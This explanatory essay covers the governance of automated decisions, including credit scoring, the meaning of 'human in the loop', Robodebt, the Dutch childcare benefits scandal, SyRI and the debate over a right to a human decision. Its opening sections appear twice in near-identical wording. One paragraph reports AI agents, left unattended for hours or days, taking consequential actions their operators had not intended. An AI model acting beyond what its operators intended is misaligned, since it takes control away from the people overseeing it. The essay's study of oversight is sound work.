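# Governing AI decisions made without a person: human oversight, its substitutes, and the rules sector by sector

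## Decisions made without a person: the basic terms and the problem of scale

An automated decision is a decision about a person, or an action in the world, that software produces. The software does not have to use artificial intelligence. A fixed rule that turns down every applicant below a certain income also produces automated decisions. Banks use such software to refuse credit, employers use it to rank job applicants, and armies use it to select targets. The traditional safeguard is human oversight, in which a person watches the system and can step in when it goes wrong. In many settings, no person reviews individual cases any more, and lawmakers, regulators and researchers disagree about what should replace that review.

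### A loan refusal, step by step

A lender refused a loan to a German consumer, called only OQ in the court papers, because of a credit score from SCHUFA, a private German company that collects credit data. She asked SCHUFA to disclose what it held about her and to erase what was incorrect, and SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, explains to its examiners how such a refusal usually happens. Its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) concerns credit cards, and the text dates from 2007, but the steps apply to most lending that relies on scores.

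The decision starts with data from the applicant, who states her income, how long she has held her job and whether she rents her home. A credit bureau adds her balances, payment history and public records such as bankruptcies. Errors can enter here. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the same manual, describes a bank that does not report its customers' credit limits. The scoring model may then substitute a customer's highest past balance for the missing limit. Suppose her limit is $10,000, her highest past balance $2,000 and her current balance $1,800. She is using 18% of her credit, but the model computes 90%. This may lower her score, and a clerk who sees only the score cannot detect the error.

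Next, the model turns the data into a number. FICO scores, the best-known in the United States, run from 300 to 850 and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the following 24 months. The bank must choose a cut-off to turn the score into a decision. Many banks set one range for automatic approval and another for automatic refusal, and some add rules, for instance about past bankruptcy. Staff may review certain applicants who fall outside the approval range and approve someone the system would have declined, which bankers call a low-side override. They may also decline someone the system would have approved, which is a high-side override. The bank then notifies the applicants it has refused, who borrow elsewhere or do without the money.

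People can be involved at several stages. Managers choose the cut-off and check that the model still predicts defaults. An analyst can review an application before the answer goes out. Afterwards, somebody can correct the file or hear an appeal, which is a request for a person with the power to change the decision to reconsider it. OQ had to rely on this last stage, and went to SCHUFA, then to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, and then to court.

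### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe these positions in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop when they must approve each decision before it takes effect, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. These terms are less precise than they seem, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the person's causal role instead. In their account, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

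Requiring a person's approval differs from giving a person a veto in what happens when that person does nothing. If a bank clerk is ill, no refusals go out when each one needs the clerk's signature, but all of them go out when they are sent at six o'clock unless the clerk stops them. An older and influential scale of automation puts these arrangements at neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, as though the veto were only slightly more automated than the signature. Baum and Laux object that the human role changes in kind between the two levels.

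Baum and Laux also separate three ways of being on the loop by when the person acts. Someone may watch in real time and intervene at once, go through the logs every week and adjust the system, or set its permitted behaviour in advance and revise those limits in light of the results. Only the person watching in real time can alter the decision now being made. Where people only set limits and review results, the common term is human out of the loop, but Baum and Laux count this as a form of being on the loop because people can still correct the process. A weekly audit may help people who apply for a loan next month, but it does not change the decision already made about this applicant.

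The labels apply to individual decisions, not whole machines. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and can correct the braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand. Similarly, a bank that automatically rejects applicants with low scores and sends doubtful cases to an analyst has a person in the loop for only some applicants.

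Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, draw the line differently. Following European Union guidelines of 2019, they match the arrangement to the risk, with people in the loop for high and medium risks and on the loop for low ones. A further category, human in command, covers ultimate authority over the system. Their person in the loop gives real-time feedback that guides or corrects the output. A reviewer who can correct a loan decision would seem to qualify even if the decision would take effect without her, although Baum and Laux's test puts her on the loop. A rule that requires "a human in the loop" without defining the phrase could therefore permit either arrangement.

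A gate is not necessarily the safer design just because nothing passes without a person. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point to systems whose designers include a person to tick a box, with no real provision for that person's judgement. Baum and Laux similarly describe a reviewer who clicks "approve" every time. They reserve the term human overseer for someone with the preparation and position to monitor a system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. Whether a token click satisfies the law is a separate question.

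### Speed, volume and loss of skill

Continuous human involvement fails most clearly when a system acts too fast for a person to keep up. Requiring a driver to approve emergency braking would defeat its purpose, and an off switch would be useless because the car would stop or crash before the driver could reach it. Manheim and Homewood mention fuel injector pumps, which also run too quickly for a person to supervise. Engineers instead define in advance what the pump may do. This works because they can foresee its operating conditions, and it gets much harder when conditions change or when what the system can do has no clear limits.

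AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps without approval of each one, raise a related difficulty. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in September that over the summer agents had taken consequential actions their operators had not intended. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, the operators set a task and left the agent to work on it for hours or days, with little or no further involvement. A person might have had time to approve each step, but an agent that stops for approval at every step saves its operator much less work, so operators have a reason not to require it.

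Speed is a weak objection to human review in lending, since most applicants can wait a day for an answer. Volume is the greater problem. If a person must review every decision, the number of reviewers needed is the number of decisions a day, times the minutes each review takes, divided by the minutes in a working day. At five minutes each, 10,000 decisions a day require 50,000 minutes of review, or about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. At one minute each, they require about 21 reviewers.

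Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that over 90% of its loans involve no human intervention on its part. Fintool's *Upstart Reports Strong Q3 2025 Results and Provides Q4 2025 Outlook* (2025) puts the figure for the third quarter of 2025 at 91% of 428,000 loans. That is about 389,000 automated loans, or roughly 4,200 a day. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 44 people working eight hours a day, weekends included. These figures leave out the applicants the system turned down, who have the most reason to want a review.

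A company that arranged $2.9 billion of loans in those three months could afford 44 salaries. The average loan was roughly $6,800, and five minutes of an analyst's time costs little by comparison. So I don't think volume makes review impossible, at least in lending.

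## Decisions made without a person: the basic terms and the problem of scale

An automated decision is a decision about a person, or an action in the world, that software produces. The software need not use artificial intelligence. A fixed rule that rejects every applicant below a certain income also produces automated decisions. Banks use such software to refuse credit, employers use it to rank job applicants, and armies use it to select targets. The traditional safeguard is human oversight, in which a person watches the system and can step in when it goes wrong. In many settings, people no longer review individual cases, and lawmakers, regulators and researchers disagree about what should replace that review.

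### A loan refusal, step by step

A lender refused a loan to a German consumer, identified in court papers only as OQ, because of her credit score. The score came from SCHUFA, a private German company that collects credit data. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and erase anything incorrect, and SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the usual steps leading to such a refusal in its manual for examiners, *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024). The text dates from 2007 and concerns credit cards, but the steps also apply to most lending that relies on scores.

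The route starts with data. The applicant states her income, how long she has held her job and whether she rents her home. A credit bureau adds her balances, her payment history, and public records such as bankruptcies. Errors can enter here. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the same manual, describes a bank that does not report its customers' credit limits. The scoring model may then use the highest balance a customer ever ran up instead. Suppose her limit is $10,000, her highest past balance $2,000 and her current balance $1,800. She is using 18% of her credit, but the model computes 90%. Her score may fall as a result, and a clerk who sees only the score cannot detect the error.

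Next, the model turns the data into a score. FICO scores, the best known in the United States, run from 300 to 850 and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. The bank must choose a cut-off before the score can decide an application. Some banks set one range of scores for automatic approval and another for automatic refusal, and they may add rules, for instance about past bankruptcy. Staff may review certain applicants who fall outside the approval range. They may approve someone the system would have declined (a low-side override) or decline someone it would have approved (a high-side override). Applicants who are refused do without the money or borrow elsewhere.

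People can be involved at several points in this process. Managers choose the cut-off and check that the model still predicts defaults. An analyst can review an application before the decision is sent. Afterwards, someone can correct the file or hear an appeal, which is a request for a fresh review by a person with the power to change the decision. OQ had to seek a remedy after the decision had been made. She went to SCHUFA, then to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, and then to court.

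### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually say that a person is in the loop when that person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. These terms are less precise than they seem, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the person's causal role instead. On their definition, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

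A system that needs a person's approval differs from one that a person can veto in what happens when the person does nothing. If a bank requires a clerk's signature on every refusal, none go out on a day the clerk is ill, but if refusals go out at six o'clock unless a clerk stops them, they all do. An older, influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements at neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, which suggests that the veto is only slightly more automated than the signature. Baum and Laux object that the human role changes in kind between the two levels.

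They also separate three ways of being on the loop by when the person acts. The person may watch in real time and intervene at once, review the logs every week and adjust the system, or set its permitted behaviour in advance and revise those limits in light of the results. Only the person watching in real time can alter a decision in progress. When people only set limits and review results, the arrangement is commonly called human out of the loop, but Baum and Laux count it as on the loop because people can still correct the process. A weekly audit may help people who apply for a loan next month, but it does not change the decision on the applicant's own loan.

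The labels apply to individual decisions, not to whole systems. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and can affect the emergency braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand. Similarly, a bank that automatically declines applicants with low scores and sends doubtful cases to an analyst has a person in the loop for some applicants but not for others.

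Definitions of a human in the loop differ. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) follows European Union guidelines from 2019 and matches the type of oversight to the risk, with people in the loop for high and medium risks and on the loop for low ones. A third category, human in command, covers ultimate authority over the system. In this paper, a person in the loop gives real-time feedback that guides or corrects the output. A reviewer who can correct a loan decision would seem to qualify even if the decision would take effect without her, whereas Baum and Laux's test puts her on the loop. A rule that requires "a human in the loop" without defining the phrase could therefore permit either arrangement.

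Requiring a person to approve everything does not by itself make the gate the safer design. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe systems whose designers include a person to tick a box, with no real provision for that person's judgement. Baum and Laux make a similar point about the reviewer who clicks "approve" every time. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. Whether a token click satisfies the law is a separate question.

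### Speed, volume and loss of skill

Continuous human involvement fails most clearly when a system acts too fast for a person to respond. An approval gate on emergency braking would defeat the purpose of the brakes, and an off switch would be useless because the car would stop or crash before the driver could reach it. Manheim and Homewood mention fuel injector pumps, which also run too quickly for a person to supervise. Engineers control these pumps by defining in advance what they may do. This works because engineers can foresee the pumps' operating conditions, and it gets much harder when conditions change or the system's possible actions have no clear limits.

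AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps without approval of each one, raise a related difficulty. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in September 2026 about incidents in which agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. He said the operators set a task and left the agent to work for hours or days with little or no further involvement (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Each step might have been slow enough for a person to approve, but an agent that stops for approval at every step saves its operator much less work.

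In lending, volume is a stronger objection to a gate than speed, since most applicants can wait a day for an answer. The number of reviewers a gate requires is the number of decisions a day times the minutes each review takes, divided by the minutes in a working day. Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day at five minutes each takes 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours, which requires about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. At one minute each, it requires about 21.

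Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that over 90% of its loans involve no human intervention by Upstart. Fintool's *Upstart Reports Strong Q3 2025 Results and Provides Q4 2025 Outlook* (2025) gives the figure for that quarter as 91% of 428,000 loans. That is about 389,000 automated loans, or about 4,200 a day, and reviewing each for five minutes would occupy about 44 people every day, including weekends. This count excludes rejected applicants, who have the most reason to want a review.

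A company that arranged $2.9 billion of loans in those three months could afford forty-four salaries. The average loan was roughly $6,800, so five minutes of an analyst's time would cost little by comparison. Human review is therefore possible at this volume, at least in lending, but its cost rises with every decision, and the easiest way for a manager to cut that cost is to allow less time per file. A reviewer who takes five minutes per file sees 96 files a day, and one who takes a single minute sees 480. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, the faster reviewer has to find about five errors among her 480 files, with one minute to check each file.

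The other way to need fewer reviewers is to send them fewer cases. If the bank refers only one application in ten to an analyst, it needs about 10 reviewers instead of 104, and they can still spend the full five minutes on each case. This is called escalation, because the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Its weakness is that somebody must choose beforehand which cases are doubtful. The customer with the missing credit limit may have a score so low that the system declines her without referring her to an analyst.

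Financial firms have so far been more cautious with AI agents than with scores. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, but most of these agents make recommendations and people decide. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports 105 full responses, so 2% is about two firms, and the results describe only the firms that took part. The figures also don't show how long people spend on each recommendation before deciding.

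Even a firm with enough time and money may run short of people who can do the reviewing. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the ironies of automation, because the machine takes over the routine work and leaves people the harder job of supervising it with less practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, from July 2026, applies this to AI. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by software, and drafts none, may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. As the system performs better, people hand it more work and have fewer occasions to exercise the judgement that reviewing requires.

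This argument seems right in direction, but the lawyer is hypothetical, and the article doesn't include any measurement of how fast such skill decays. According to the article, Anthropic, an AI company that tracks how people use its models, also declines to predict wholesale deskilling. Experiments on reviewers are more direct evidence of how many errors people miss today. In lending, the FDIC observed in 2007 that manual underwriting had become less popular as automated systems improved, so presumably fewer analysts now learn the work by doing it.

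Baum and Laux also worry that a doctor who works for years with a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate may come to see danger as the system represents it. She could still override an alert, but her judgement would no longer be fully independent of the system she is checking.

As a remedy, the World Economic Forum article proposes that reviewers practice without the machine, as pilots must regularly fly by hand. If each reviewer spends one day in five deciding cases unaided, only four days remain for review, so 130 reviewers are needed instead of 104.

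### The parties and the rules

Four parties recur in disputes about automated decisions: the provider, which builds or sells the system; the deployer, which uses it to make decisions; the person affected; and the regulator, which enforces the rules. Upstart is a provider, and the banks that lend through it are deployers, which can specify the kinds of loan they will make. In OQ's case, SCHUFA supplied the score, the lender used it, and the Hesse commissioner was the regulator.

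When a provider and a deployer both contribute to a decision, neither may be held responsible for it. The scoring company can say it only calculated a credit score, and the bank can say it only followed the score. This gap was central to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision.

Some laws cover every sector. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that machines make alone, whether about a loan or a job, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning those in listed sensitive uses or products. Other rules cover one sector, such as the FDIC's guidance for banks. The British government prefers to work through sector regulators. In January the minister Lord Leong told the Lords that existing regulators would apply shared principles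 such as safety and fairness, with oversight fitted to the risks of each sector (Hansard, 2026). In June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond opened a debate on whether the country needs a cross-sector AI law and said that it does (Hansard, 2026).

The main argument for sector rules is that a bank examiner knows what a cut-off score is and a general AI regulator may not. However, some systems belong to no sector. Nikhil Rathi of the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, told MPs in October that tools that give general information without making an individual recommendation are currently not regulated at all.

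### The claim that humans must always keep control

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a Prime Minister's Office statement of 30 November, Andy Burnham called on nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will seek an international agreement on it, the Manchester Compact, when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, similarly said at the G20 a year before Burnham's statement that ultimate responsibility for decisions must always remain with human beings, Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports. President Trump rejects international guardrails, and wrote in September that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

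Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, not credit scoring. But "always" and "AI systems" are broad enough to cover a bank's automated decisions, and what the principle requires of the bank depends on what control means. If control means a gate, where a person must approve each decision, every automated refusal needs a reviewer, and automatic emergency braking violates the principle whenever it activates. Burnham's more detailed wording suggests a switch, which lets people intervene when needed. The first of the statement's four guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. On that reading, a bank may refuse OQ's loan without a clerk, provided someone can find out whether her file was wrong and correct it.

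## How automated decisions infringe rights, liberties and freedoms

Most of the rights that automated decisions can infringe are older than computers. Treaties and constitutions promise people a fair hearing, equal treatment, privacy, freedom of speech and assembly, and a remedy when the state wrongs them, and many also promise social security. An official working by hand can violate any of these rights, but automation can spread the harm of a misread rule from one official's cases to everyone the rule covers. The clerk who answers the phone may have no way to see the mistake. The best-documented cases come from welfare, where public inquiries later examined the files.

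### One wrong rule for everyone: Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, which the press called Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The scheme's central step was a division and used no artificial intelligence. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The overview of its report appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

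Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on what she earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had each claimant's fortnightly declarations of earnings. The tax office had only the total that an employer reported, often for the whole tax year. Software compared the two, and where they differed the department told the claimant to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or if she confirmed the employer's total because it was correct, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. If the averaged earnings would have reduced her benefit, the department presumed it had overpaid her and demanded the money back, and it could add a 10% penalty.

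Suppose a claimant earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She declares her income truthfully and claims benefits only while out of work. Her employer reports A$19,500 for the year, which the software divides by 26, assigning her A$750 in every fortnight. She now appears to have hidden A$750 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, or A$9,750 in all. In the other 13 she appears to have declared too much, but she received no benefit then, so nothing offsets the debt.

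The size of the debt depends on the benefit formula. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no income she is entitled to A$500, but an imaginary income of A$750 reduces the calculated amount to A$175 (500 − 0.5 × 650). The difference of A$325 over 13 fortnights makes a debt of A$4,225, which the penalty raises to about A$4,650, although she owes nothing.

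Income averaging is reliable only when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't match.

The department had matched its records with the tax office's for years, but until Robodebt a mismatch only started an inquiry. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years and to supply most of a planned A$1.7 billion in savings. This was feasible only if officers stayed out of most cases. From September 2016 the department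 sent 20,000 letters a week. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

The burden of proof had moved to claimants, who had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department, so managers could have foreseen that averaging would settle most cases. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of the people in the online system.

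The scheme infringed the right to social security because it took back money that the law had granted. It also infringed the right to a fair hearing because it treated people's silence as proof that they owed money. Media reports described a young man's suicide and families who received demands at Christmas.

### Variables that stand in for origin or sex

Equality law forbids treating people worse because of their ethnic origin or sex. It also restricts rules that mention neither but mainly disadvantage one group, which lawyers call indirect discrimination. One case before the Court of Justice of the European Union concerned a Spanish rule that excluded domestic workers from unemployment benefits. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, uses the case to show how to measure such an effect. The scheme for domestic workers covered 366,991 women and 17,171 men, while the general scheme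 covered 7,770,798 women and 8,101,899 men. The number of women in the domestic workers' scheme divided by the number in the general scheme is about 22 times the same figure for men. This multiple is called the odds ratio, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Software applying the Spanish rule would produce the same disparity even if it held no data on sex.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both kinds of discrimination. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards registered childcare, and in 2013 it began scoring applications with a "risk classification model", which estimated how likely each was to contain errors. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) recounts, one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their payments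 and investigated them. The civil servant handling each case could not see which information had produced the score.

Officials then applied severe rules. If a childcare contract lacked a signature, or a parent paid their own contribution late, officials could accuse the parent of fraud and demand large sums at once. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which rewarded officials for seizing money whether or not the accusation was correct. Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their jobs, homes or marriages, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

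Amnesty International does not attribute all of this to the model, and the harshest steps came from laws and people. Officials handled the cases after selection, so the scheme would have appeared to have a human in the loop.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights obtained data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018. Equinet reports that the odds of being selected by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for people of Dutch descent in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. At the 2018 ratio, if half of all parents had been of foreign descent, they would have made up about 85 of every 100 parents selected. The Institute treated this disparity as enough to presume indirect discrimination, so the tax authority had to disprove it in each individual complaint. The ratios do not separate the effect of the nationality field from that of other inputs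 that correlate with descent.

Amnesty International wants a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in this kind of risk scoring, along with proxies such as postcodes. An auditor can easily check whether a model contains a nationality field, but finding a proxy is harder and requires the information about people's origins that the ban would keep out of the model. NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission went further and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

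### Decisions without notice or reasons

Due process normally requires the state to tell people what it has decided and why, and to let them answer before it acts. Without reasons, people cannot tell which evidence would help them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may not even know that a machine has decided about them. OQ, the woman refused a loan in Germany, at least learned her score. Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, and Dutch parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer.

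People refused South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had to appeal online, the same way they had applied. The grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income. Gaffley explains in *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* that regulations of April 2022 limited applications to the internet and in many cases made the result of automated bank and database checks final. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated the target group at 18.3 million. The fall does not show how many of the excluded people were entitled to the grant, but the gap is far too large for a few faulty records to explain. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed.

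### Linked records and the right to privacy

The Dutch government's SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") was broader than Robodebt, which matched records from two agencies. Legislation from 2014 let municipalities, the tax authority and other agencies pool up to 17 categories of records, including work, tax, property, housing, education, debts and benefits. An intermediary replaced names with codes, and software ran the pooled records through a risk model. If a person's records fitted a pattern of possible fraud, an agency could receive a "risk report" and investigate. The government kept the model and its risk indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt their behaviour.

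Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued the Dutch state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight benefit fraud. But they found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life, because nobody outside the government could check how the model worked and the law did not require the agencies to tell people about a risk report. They also saw a danger that the model would connect poverty or a migrant background with fraud, since the agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The state did not appeal.

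The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, because privacy law protects people from the search itself, including the great majority whose records contain nothing suspicious. But the judges did not forbid governments to link data, and a more transparent law with tighter limits might have survived. Similar systems remain in use elsewhere. Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty International's warning that Danish fraud-detection algorithms expose welfare recipients to excessive monitoring and discrimination.

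### Monitoring that deters speech and protest

Face recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong person, and it can infringe rights even when the match is correct. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on social media, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro days later, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It reasoned that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester could discourage other people from speaking and assembling.

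Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is difficult to measure because people who stay at home leave no record of the protest they would have joined, so courts hear only from those who, like Glukhin, did protest. Platforms restrict speech more directly when their software removes a post, but the author at least knows that the post is gone.

### Nobody answerable

Human rights law also guarantees an effective remedy, meaning access to a body that can establish a violation and put it right. In principle, Robodebt's victims could turn to several such bodies, but the Royal Commission found that no institutional check seriously hindered the scheme until two court cases in 2019.

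In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave him a false account of why the legal objection no longer applied, and he concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the legislation. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal. Some claimants won at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Officials corrected those debts, did not appeal and went on averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

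An appeal that repairs one case and leaves the rule in place does little for the other claimants. When the first woman reached the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a ruling. Only the second case, *Amato*, produced a declaration, in November 2019, that averaged income could not establish a debt. Shortly before that, the government had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. It later wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion, which included refunding A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Applying one rule uniformly had spread the error, but it also allowed the government to undo the debts together, at least financially.

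Compensation for the harm itself took longer. A first class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers reopened the case, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Under the terms in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), most eligible people can choose a fixed payment, which the lawyers expected to be between A$350 and A$1,750, or an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for personal injury. Close relatives can claim for psychiatric illness if a debt materially contributed to a death. The government admitted no liability.

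About A$403.6 million would remain for claimants after a litigation funder's proposed commission. The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be about A$3,200. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings ministers had expected.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal and another had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, and it referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial. Neither finding concerned the division by 26, for which nobody was held responsible.

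The Dutch government has paid much more to each victim. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised parent is due at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. Those awards total roughly €1.8 billion. The full budget, which also covers further damages, debts and support for families, is €11.3 billion, according to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Parents and others had filed 19,903 objections to decisions within the redress scheme, and officials had dealt with 11,200.

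Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body with power to audit them. From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to Australia's privacy principles must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially informs, as The Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains. Under that rule, Robodebt's victims could have learned that a computer was involved, but not how it had calculated their debts. The government is still consulting on a wider framework, and in September the independent MP Kate Chaney put forward her own bill, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The legal scholar Terry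 Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but barely touch the structural reasons why governments build such schemes.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Robodebt wronged people because its results were inaccurate and its procedure was unfair. It is harder to say whether an accurate and fair machine could still wrong someone simply because no person made the decision. Those who think so want a right to a human decision, which goes further than a right to appeal to a human afterwards.

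One argument against automated decisions is that dignity entitles a person to be considered as an individual by another person, whereas a statistical model judges her by what people with similar records have done. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, 2019) makes a political version of the argument. It argues that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgement, as a juror may one day be a defendant. A machine, however accurate, is never open to judgement in this way. This argument is strongest for criminal trials and much weaker for benefit calculations, where the official follows a formula and may never expect to claim benefits herself.

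Others argue from responsibility, since a person can explain a decision, regret it and take the blame, and software cannot. But requiring a human signature may only provide someone to blame. The EDPS cautions that human involvement should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Blaming a clerk who routinely signs off debts calculated by averaging is a poor substitute for holding the officials who chose that method accountable.

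The strongest objection to automated decisions seems to be that they can deny people the chance to be heard. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), links human judgement to individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, including facts that no rule-maker foresaw. Software can weigh only what its designers gave it a way to record. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system, but that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it.

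The Dutch redress scheme offers some evidence for this. Staff first checked each application quickly and later assessed it in full, with more time, more information and more opportunity for parents to tell their story. About 14,740 parents were recognised as victims only in the full assessment, a third of all those eventually recognised. The comparison cannot separate the effect of listening from that of better files, and people presumably carried out both stages.

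Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He compares machines with the officials who would actually replace them, who are tired, inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced. Officials also sort people into categories and cannot always give the true reasons for their decisions. If a tested model makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a human exposes more people to wrong decisions. A hearing does not always require a human decision-maker either, since a system can let people see and correct their data. Huq proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce. In the narrow sense, a model is calibrated if, for example, the predicted outcome occurs for about 20 in 100 of the people to whom it assigns a 20% risk. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality.

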